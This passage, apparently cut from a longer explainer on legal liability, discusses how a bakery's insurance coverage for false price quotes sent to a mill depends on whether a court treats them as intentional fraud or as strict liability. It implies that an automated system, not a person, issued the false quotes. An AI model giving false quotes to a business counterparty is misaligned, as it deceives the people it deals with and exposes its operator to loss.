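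But the reason could matter a great deal to the bakery, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended. If a court calls the false quotes intentional fraud, the insurer may refuse to pay, even though no human at the bakery meant to deceive anyone. Under strict liability, the bakery is more likely to be covered, so the mill is more likely to be paid.
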